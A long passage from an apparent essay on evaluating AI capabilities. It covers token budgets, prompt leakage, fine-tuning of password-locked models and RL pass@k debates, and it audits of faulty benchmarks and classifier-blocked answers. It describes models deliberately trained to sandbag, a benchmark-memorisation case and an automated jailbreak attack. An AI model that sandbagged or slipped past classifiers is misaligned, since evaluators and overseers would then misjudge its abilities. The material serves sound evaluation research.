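A fixed token budget also cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. AISI measures this with an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models on its security tasks, the estimated horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. On one simulated attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no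 model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a tester had stopped at 2.5 million and reported that models couldn't manage a day's work, that result would have reflected the token limit rather than the models' ability.

Budgets can also distort comparisons over time. When AISI used the larger budget, the trend in horizons for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper, which AISI attributes to newer models gaining more from extra tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that newer models start from higher scores and can use larger budgets, but finds no consistent trend in how much they gain per token. On either account, a small fixed budget will hide more of what a newer model can do.

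Larger budgets don't help everywhere. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On the five benchmarks outside security, it used budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, kept rising well past the usual budget. The sample had only 12 problems, though, so solving one more raises the score by about eight points. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

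Which curve is relevant also depends on whether the user would get feedback on the model's answers. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt. After each submission, the model was told either whether the answer was right or only that it had been saved, depending on the condition. Feedback made the most difference on software repairs and on a set of difficult academic questions. A programmer with a good set of automatic checks can provide such feedback, but someone asking an academic question usually can't, since they would need to know the answer already. A high score with feedback is therefore a wedge case against "cannot" for the programmer, but may not be one for the person asking the academic question.

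A tester can also use the curve to decide where to stop. AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at small budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that will fail anyway. AISI presents the lowest point as a good compromise between thoroughness and expense.

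That point is useful for estimating what a task will cost, but it is a poor basis for reporting that a model cannot do the task. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. If each attempt used its whole budget, the larger budget would cost 25 times as much and produce six times as many successes, so each success would cost about four times as much. A tester who minimised cost per success would choose the smaller budget and report 5%. An attacker who needed only one success, and could afford the larger budget, would care more about the 30%.

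A flat curve is better evidence of a limit than a rising one, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that turn limits, timeouts or poor handling of the model's context can also flatten a curve. In Project Naptime, for example, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 on the corrected memory test with Meta's prompt after both ten and twenty attempts, so its curve appeared to have levelled off. It scored 0.55 with twenty attempts in the new harness, so something other than the number of attempts had been limiting its score.

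A well-supported negative report therefore has to cover the budget and the other test conditions. For example, testers might report that the model solved none of the tasks in five attempts of 50 million tokens each, that partial progress stopped increasing after 10 million tokens, that two harnesses and a helpful-only version gave the same result, and that reviewers of the transcripts found no failures with an obvious fix. A later team could still find a wedge case, but it would know which conditions had not been tried.

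## Whether the prompt or the training supplied the answer

The harder a tester searches for a prompt that works, the more likely the successful prompt is to contain part of the answer, in which case the success is due to the tester rather than the model. Fine-tuning has the same problem, because its examples may teach the model the ability that the tester claims to have found.

### Help in the prompt

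Leakage occurs when the prompt, the examples or the tester's choices help the model towards the answer. Suppose a tester asks whether six consecutive whole numbers can add up to 1,000, and a model wrongly answers yes. The hard step is to notice that any six consecutive whole numbers include exactly three odd ones, so their sum is always odd. The tester adds a hint: "Remember that six consecutive whole numbers always have an odd sum." The model now answers no, but with the hint this requires only recognising that 1,000 is even. If "Work through the problem carefully" had produced the same answer, the success would have been the model's own, because that instruction contains nothing about this problem.

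The tester can also supply the answer by choosing which run to report, even if none of the prompts contains a hint. If the model answers yes or no at random, a tester who tries ten wordings has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one "no". If the tester reports only that run, it looks like the effect of a better prompt.

Psychologists know the problem from Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. Hans was responding to small movements that people unknowingly made when his taps reached the right number. An honest tester can leak answers to a language model too. Using a questioner who doesn't know the answer also works for prompts, because a tester who writes the prompt before seeing the questions can't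 put the answers in it.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) calls a prompt "reasonable" if it doesn't itself effectively provide the ability in question. Its example is translating single words from French to English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but putting a French-English dictionary in the prompt isn't. Many prompts fall in between. If a prompt lists fifty words with their translations, the model's answers on those fifty show almost nothing about its ability to translate, but its answers on other words are still evidence of that ability.

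Examples in a prompt can also correct an unfair comparison. Earlier work had found language models less reliable than people on nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets needs are missing", where "are" has to agree with "keys". But the people had received instructions and training, while the models had received only the test sentences. In a 2022 reanalysis, Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind gave large models a simple prompt with comparable examples, and they did better than the people had. He also found signs in the earlier data that people initially did no better than chance on the difficult sentences. The prompt probably didn't supply the answers, since it contained much less material than the human training and the models also handled deeper nesting than anyone had tested on people.

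Examples in a prompt can change a score even when they contain nothing about the test question. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report by the model's developers, found that longer worked examples generally raised scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The developers chose examples that worked well across several models, so they are less likely to have tailored the prompt to their own.

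### Unlocking an ability that is known to be there

When fine-tuning improves an ordinary model, it is hard to tell whether the ability was there before. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to give good solutions when the prompt began and ended with a password ("This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"). Without the password, or with a wrong one, the model learned to imitate the poor solutions of a much smaller model, Pythia-1B, so it behaved like a model that deliberately underperforms. Greenblatt and colleagues then fine-tuned it without the password and measured how much of its performance came back.

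On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model can learn less from a one-letter answer. Examples from one branch of mathematics restored performance in the others. When one password hid both programming and mathematics, examples from one usually restored performance in both.

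One solution can't teach a model to program, and the experiment includes a rough check on this. Pythia-1B still programmed poorly after Greenblatt and colleagues trained it to imitate the strong model's solutions to about 380 programming problems, a tenth of the total. They also fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's bad answers, which should have taught them nothing useful, but scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Some of the recovery may therefore have come from disturbing the lock, though this effect was small compared with that of good examples.

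Good examples may not exist for abilities that exceed the testers' own. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried rewarding the locked model's own correct answers. This often worked if the locked model was sometimes right. When it imitated Pythia-1B on mathematics, the results were worse because it was rarely right and there was little to reward. Fine-tuning on mediocre examples also left performance well below what the model could do with the password, so testers can't conclude from a disappointing result after fine-tuning that an ability is missing.

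Abilities hidden by recent fine-tuning may be unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment, models that had been locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that their training may have made the good behaviour more prominent than a naturally hidden ability would be. Their experiment shows that an ability known to be present can return quickly, but not that every ability that appears quickly was already there.

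### When training adds the ability

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) states that a latent ability and an absent one can produce the same score before training, and that in both cases the score can improve as the model sees more data. Knowing the type of training is also not enough to tell the two cases apart. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on good examples may teach a model behaviour it would never have produced itself, while training by reward may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

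The distinction doesn't matter for some claims. If anyone can download a model's weights and fine-tune them on 500 examples, then C includes that fine-tuning, and a dangerous ability is dangerous whether the examples revealed it or taught it. But if users can only send prompts, an ability that the tester taught is not a wedge case against the released model. Greenblatt and colleagues use this narrower sense when they define a model as having an ability if a reasonable prompt could bring it out.

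In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. Nobody shows the model a solution, so the method seems to avoid the problem of examples, and many researchers took its large gains as evidence that the model had discovered new ways to reason.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

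Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether the original model, called the base model, could already solve the same problems if it had enough attempts. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

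Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models from several families on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts each. For the programming and visual problems, the starting model had already received some other training. They gave both models the same prompts, with no solved examples. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts.

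In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 mathematics problems and also tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, other problems | pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

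Training nearly tripled the share of the other problems that the model solved at the first attempt, but with 256 attempts per problem, it solved about 43 fewer of them than before training. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises one rate to 60% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 30%, while pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

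The trained models also solved almost no problems that the base models couldn't. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. In contrast, training on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, raised the success rate at every number of attempts, so it probably did supply something new.

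*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) supports this conclusion with a sampling method that involves no training. The method favours complete answers that already have a high probability under the base model. With one answer per problem, it performed roughly as well as reinforcement learning.

A base model given hundreds of attempts may get a problem right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. To account for this, Yue and colleagues removed problems that a model could occasionally answer without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30, and saw a similar pattern. They also read the successful answers to the hardest problems and found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution for five of the six AIME problems they could judge, and for 24 of 25 on the easier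 GSM8K. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the objection further in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counting an attempt as a success only if another model judged that the reasoning was correct as well as the answer. By this measure, the trained version of Qwen2.5-32B stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The difference was smaller on two easier sets, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

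The judge was a small model that makes mistakes, although Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and inspected some of its verdicts themselves. Wrongly accepting a few flawed solutions would mostly have helped the base model, which often reached the right answer by bad reasoning, so such mistakes are unlikely to explain the trained model's lead. But if the judge wrongly rejected the base model's less polished solutions, that could explain part of the lead.

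Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and p_c the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In their simplified version of the training, the average reward signal for sound reasoning is proportional to

(1 − p_c)(α − β).

This is positive whenever α exceeds β, so sound reasoning becomes more common even though the checker doesn't evaluate it. But the argument assumes that some attempts are sound and can be rewarded, so it can't show that training will produce a sound solution to a problem on which the model never reasons soundly.

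Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, that the fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance of success per attempt is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can't increase the number of problems the model can solve, but it can make the model's answers less varied and cause it to lose solutions to other problems.

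Chen and colleagues found that some problems a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number that it could solve before. Some of the apparent gains could be chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and they analyse this noise separately. In a second experiment, which is less vulnerable to this noise, they trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

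This result is surprising because the training only made the failed attempts less likely. It contained no correct answers to those problems, so it can't have supplied the solutions. The gains were modest, though. With a refined version of the method, pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On the three other tests it rose by at most 0.4 points. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) had also found, in *The Invisible Leash?*, that models lose more solvable problems than they gain through ordinary training.

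### Random rewards and remembered tests

Training that rewards answers at random can't teach a model which ones are correct. Yet *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Most of the improvement on that test therefore seems to have required no information about which answers were right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes using random rewards to find abilities that a model has but rarely shows.

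Even when a success comes from the model, the model may be remembering the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random rewards helped Qwen but did little for a Llama model and eventually made it worse. The paper attributes Qwen's gains to contamination, meaning that test problems had appeared in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. Other researchers point to a quirk of the training algorithm or to the strength of the starting model, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

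Contamination also weakens some of the evidence in the main dispute. If Qwen had seen the problems, a high pass@256 might show only that it could eventually recall a solution. This concern applies to Yue and colleagues' results on older tests, though they found the same pattern with a Llama model.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Recent work mostly suggests that training both draws out abilities the base model already had and adds to them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong at temperature zero but right after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training came from formatting, but longer training also modestly improved reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that base models scored higher when the grader accepted a correct answer in any marked box, so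 training had partly taught models where to put their answers. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that models improve mainly on easy problems. Learning hard problems can extend what a model can solve, but it also makes the model forget some easy ones.

The difference between a new ability and an existing one is also a matter of degree. If a solution requires fifty steps and the base model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 98%, it will succeed 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* attributes the gains from reinforcement learning to better performance on familiar steps, which brings previously unsolvable problems within reach. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed, and Yue and colleagues accept that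 with an astronomical number even random text would contain a solution.

On some tasks, models seem to discover something new during training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports long periods of almost no progress followed by sudden success, and interprets this as models learning new procedures. The same pattern could arise if a very rare success occurred and training then reinforced it. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial tasks to control what each model had seen. Models could carry their reasoning over to a rare type of context only if their original training had included at least a little of that context.

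Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore seems mainly to make a model succeed often where it used to succeed rarely, with smaller gains beyond that. Most of these studies used models of up to 32 billion parameters because of cost, so it is less clear how far this applies to the leading systems, which are trained for much longer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems the base model could solve and the trained one lost, as well as the final score. An evaluator who finds a wedge case after training a model should also publish the original model's pass@k on the same problem.

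### Controls for borrowed success

A tester can check this by giving the same prompt to a much weaker model. If the hint about six consecutive numbers also makes a weak model change its answer to "no", the hint probably supplied most of the answer. If the weak model still fails, the evidence is less clear, because the model may be unable to use the hint. "Let's think step by step" did not help small models, which suggests that the phrase does not supply the answer by itself. The same comparison works for fine-tuning. Pythia-1B, for example, still performed poorly after training on hundreds of good solutions.

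Testers can also remove the hint one part at a time to find out which words matter. Replacing the hint with a false one is often more informative. For example, if the prompt states that six consecutive numbers always have an even sum, a model that relies on the hint may answer that a sum of 1,000 is possible, while a model that can do the hard step should point out that the hint is false.

Held-out items, which the tester didn't use while looking for a prompt, show whether a success extends beyond the original question. The tester could ask whether five consecutive whole numbers can add up to 1,000 (they can, from 198 to 202) and whether seven can (they can't, because 1,000 isn't divisible by 7). Neither answer follows from the hint about odd sums. One correct reply could be a guess, but a model that guessed would get ten such questions all right only about once in a thousand tries. After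 fine-tuning, the held-out items should come from a different part of the subject, as in the experiments where examples from one branch of mathematics unlocked performance in the others. They should also be newer than the model's training data, or a good score may only reflect memory.

How much training a model needs is also evidence of whether the prompt or the training supplied the answer. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K while training only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. The model could already achieve some of that 91% before training, but 26 bytes is too little to store the arithmetic needed for the rest, so the rest must also have depended heavily on what the model already knew. Training on examples needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger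 to reach the same performance, which suggests that the examples also made the model learn details it didn't need.

Success after a small amount of training is weaker evidence that the model already had the ability when the ability is simple. One example may be enough to teach a made-up code in which each letter stands for the next one in the alphabet. Needing a large amount of training doesn't prove that the training created the ability, since the locked models needed hundreds of examples on MMLU even though they already had the knowledge. The best comparison is with a similar model known to lack the ability. If ten examples bring the tested model to 80% and leave the other near zero, the examples alone can't explain the success. If both models improve at the same rate, the training probably taught them the ability.

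## Whether a faulty test, a blocked answer or cheating explains the result

A faulty test can also lead to a claim that does not match the model's behaviour. If a grader rejects correct answers, the score is too low, and a claim that the model cannot do the task may be false from the start. A grader that accepts copied answers makes the score too high, and the model may fail on similar work with nothing to copy.

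### Apple's puzzles and the token limit

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), published by Apple researchers in June 2025, started a long argument about faulty tests. The researchers gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, and the player must move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, n actors, each with their own agent, must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

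The models had to write out every move. A simulator checked the list, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to almost zero, at about eight disks in the case of the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had most of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond a certain complexity.

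Critics replied that the models had run out of room. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767. The prompt asked for each move as three numbers in brackets. If that takes about ten tokens, the list alone needs the following:

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for one list | Share of the 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
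| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

A solution for 15 disks would exceed the token limit even at two tokens per move, so a failure at that size is not evidence about the model's reasoning. The revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks because of this concern. But the limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the model had enough tokens to write the full list of moves 25 times. Shojaee and colleagues also point out that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks and around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight.

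The first widely shared rebuttal got this calculation wrong. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Opus and Lawsen (2025) claimed that the models had to print the full list of moves at every step, so the number of tokens would grow with the square of the number of moves. They put the largest solvable puzzle at seven or eight disks, which is where accuracy had collapsed. But the prompt asked for only one complete list in the final answer, plus one for each solution the model considered while reasoning. Their formula also doesn't give the limit they report. At five tokens per move, it predicts 5 × 127², or 80,645 tokens, for seven disks, which is over the 64,000 allowed. The largest solvable puzzle would then have six disks, yet models solved more than half of the puzzles that take about a hundred moves.

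"C. Opus" was Claude Opus 4. Alex Lawsen, the human author, later said that he had meant the paper as a joke and that it was full of errors, according to The Decoder, a news site. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, used Lawsen's admission to defend Apple's results. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) still repeats the mistaken claim about quadratic growth.

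Another of the rebuttal's objections was correct, though, because some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues had kept the boat at three places while they added more pairs of actors and agents. With a boat for k people, the puzzle has a solution only if k is at least 4 or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs, so a boat for three allows at most five pairs. Every model therefore scored zero on six or more pairs, and a model that correctly replied "this is impossible" would also have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those sizes. They maintain that their finding stands because the models already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

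### What the collapse consisted of

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both experiments with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the model the current position and asked for only the next few moves, then started a new prompt from wherever it had stopped. No single answer came near a token limit, but the model still began to struggle at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks. The copies rarely broke a rule and mostly moved disks back and forth without making progress.

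In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini solved the puzzles with a boat of two, including the three-pair size at which Apple's models had collapsed, and it solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat of four. The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat of four allows a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat of three, where few sequences of crossings work. Its success therefore contradicts the general claim that reasoning models can't handle the constraints of River Crossing, but the puzzles that require the most searching remained hard.

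The stepwise experiment shows that output length was not the only cause of the Hanoi failures, but not that the models lacked the method. Suppose a model knows the method but slips on 1% of its moves. It will complete five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8%, and ten disks almost never. A graph of these figures looks like a collapse, although the model is equally accurate at every move. Its first error would come at around move 100 on average. Early errors are therefore good evidence against the token limit as the cause, but they are also what accumulated slips would produce.

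*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiment, models had to give the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle whose disks carried shuffled labels, so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed as c grew, and the curve fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors add up. Shojaee and colleagues had tried to rule out chance by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero. It failed completely on eight-disk puzzles, whereas with ordinary sampling it solved 18.2% of them and collapsed at nine disks. But temperature zero doesn't remove such errors, because a model that occasionally ranks a wrong move first will still make that move.

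A constant slip rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks, or why it sometimes went wrong earlier with twelve disks than with ten. *LEAD* (2026) describes a test that could help explain this, in which the model has to write the position of the disks after each move. The model chose badly if it makes a wrong move from a correctly recorded position, and it lost track of the disks if it records the wrong position after a correct move.

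Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models' performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps. The researchers ran the same check on the checkers puzzle to show that the result was general, but their pseudocode for that puzzle tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends. A model following it by hand would still have to search for the solution, so this check doesn't isolate the ability to follow given steps.

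Opus and Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They report "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, but they give no accuracy figures and ran few trials. According to The Decoder's summary, Lawrence Chan of METR also argued that a model that can write such a program immediately has a working understanding of the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a teacher who asks students to solve integrals by hand already has the answers and wants to see whether the students can integrate. The two sides are defending different claims, since the program shows that a model can produce the solution if its code can be run, but is little evidence of whether the model can carry out thousands of dependent steps itself. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so the model may have remembered it.

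The evidence supports the claim that several 2025 models could not reliably write out a few hundred dependent moves without a mistake, which is much narrower than Apple's claim. This inability is a weakness in a system that has to work without tools, but nobody has shown that it is a fundamental limit on reasoning.

### Audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath

Readers noticed the impossible River Crossing puzzles because mathematicians had already worked out which ones have solutions. Faults in a set of hundreds of programming tasks are harder to spot, and testers may not look for them until scores stop rising. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how this happened to a popular set of 500 tasks from open-source projects. In each task, the model receives a bug report and the code as it was before the fix. It passes if its changes satisfy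 tests that it never sees.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were at fault, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six software engineers review each one. A second team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the hidden tests required a detail that the task description didn't mention. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution failed if it used any other name. Another 26 tasks had tests for features that the description left out. In one of them, the tests covered three bugs that the original programmer had fixed at once, but the description covered only one.

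A model that solved every task except those 82 would score about 84%, so the best models had little room left to improve. Because OpenAI didn't audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably, the 59.4% figure doesn't describe the whole benchmark, and the audit would have missed most tests that were too easy to pass.

Some successes were also suspect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't specified in the description, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models and find out what they had memorized. Given a clue about a missing username, GPT-5.2 reproduced the human programmer's fix, including a check for a missing password, which wasn't in the clue. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task and its fix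 from the task's identification number.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that the company may also have had a strategic reason, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate rivals' scores. That is possible, but OpenAI published examples from its own model as well as its rivals', and anyone can compare the faulty tests with the bug reports.

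By July 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro too. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each of them several times, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 tasks (27% of the benchmark) to be broken. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken (34%). OpenAI's estimate is about 30%, but the true figure could be higher because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

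The best model scored 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, it must have passed some of them. Some broken tasks had lenient tests that accepted incomplete solutions. In others, a model may have guessed or remembered the detail that the tests required. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports one person's audit of the whole set, which found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it doesn't count tasks whose tests were too lenient. The benchmark's maintainers did not reply when the post's author reported the problem.

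FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems, had more errors than either coding benchmark was known to have. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on the benchmark's official page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the flagged problems, and Epoch released a new version in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) states that the update addressed errors in 42% of problems and left 338 problems in the benchmark. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

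Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Earlier claims had therefore understated how much of this mathematics models could do, though comparisons between models mostly held. We would expect this if the errors had lowered every model's score by about the same amount. Errors in SWE-bench Verified wouldn't affect models so evenly, because a model that had seen the answers could pass tasks on which an equally good programmer would fail.

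The tester's own software can also produce a false result. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) studied an attack that uses an automated search to find text that makes a model answer harmful requests. When they mishandled the invisible markers for blank spaces, the attack's success rate fell by 28%, and no error message appeared. A tester who made this mistake would report that the model was safer than it is. Trying the attack first on a positive control, a model on which the attack is known to work, would probably reveal the fault.

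### Claude Fable 5 and the blocked answers

A test with sound tasks and a sound grader can still fail to measure the model named in the report. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Claude Mythos 5 with added safeguards. Separate programs called classifiers screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the engineering of AI models. Fable 5 never received the flagged prompts, so a block, unlike a refusal by the model itself, doesn't show what the model would have done.

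What happened next depended on how the evaluator had connected to the model. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Through the programming interface that most evaluators used, the prompt came back with a refusal, and the evaluator could either send it to Opus 4.8 or mark it as a failure. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how evaluators dealt with this. Their choices produced different scores for what they all called Fable 5:

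| Test | Opus 4.8's answers included | Blocked prompts counted as failures | Only tasks Fable 5 completed itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (a mix of work tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% | not given |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% | not given |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks with tools) | 22.0% | not given | 22.8% |

The choice hardly mattered for the Vals Index, but on GPQA Diamond it moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th, because Opus 4.8 had supplied about 38 of the 93 points. The higher score is the right one for estimating how many science questions Anthropic's app will answer correctly, as long as the report says that two models produced it. Someone whose software receives a refusal instead of an answer from Opus 4.8 should use the lower score.

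Neither figure shows how much science Fable 5 knows. The blocked prompts never tested the model itself, which anyone who got past the classifiers would reach, so it would be a serious mistake to read 55.56% as a sign that the model is weak at biology and therefore harmless. Evaluators would need to test Fable 5 without the classifiers to show that it cannot answer these questions, and test the classifiers to show that the public cannot get the answers from it.

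Scoring only the tasks that the model completed itself has a different drawback, because the classifiers blocked science tasks much more often than others and the remaining tasks are not typical of the test. On Agents' Last Exam, where Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, the evaluators handled this by comparing it with other models on both the full set and the tasks it did not refuse. On those it did not refuse, Fable 5 scored 22.8%, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for GPT-5.5.

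These evaluators also had to notice the switch, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, recorded it in a separate log entry and not in the answer. An evaluator who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The result may soon be out of date, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time without changing the model.

### Success by cheating

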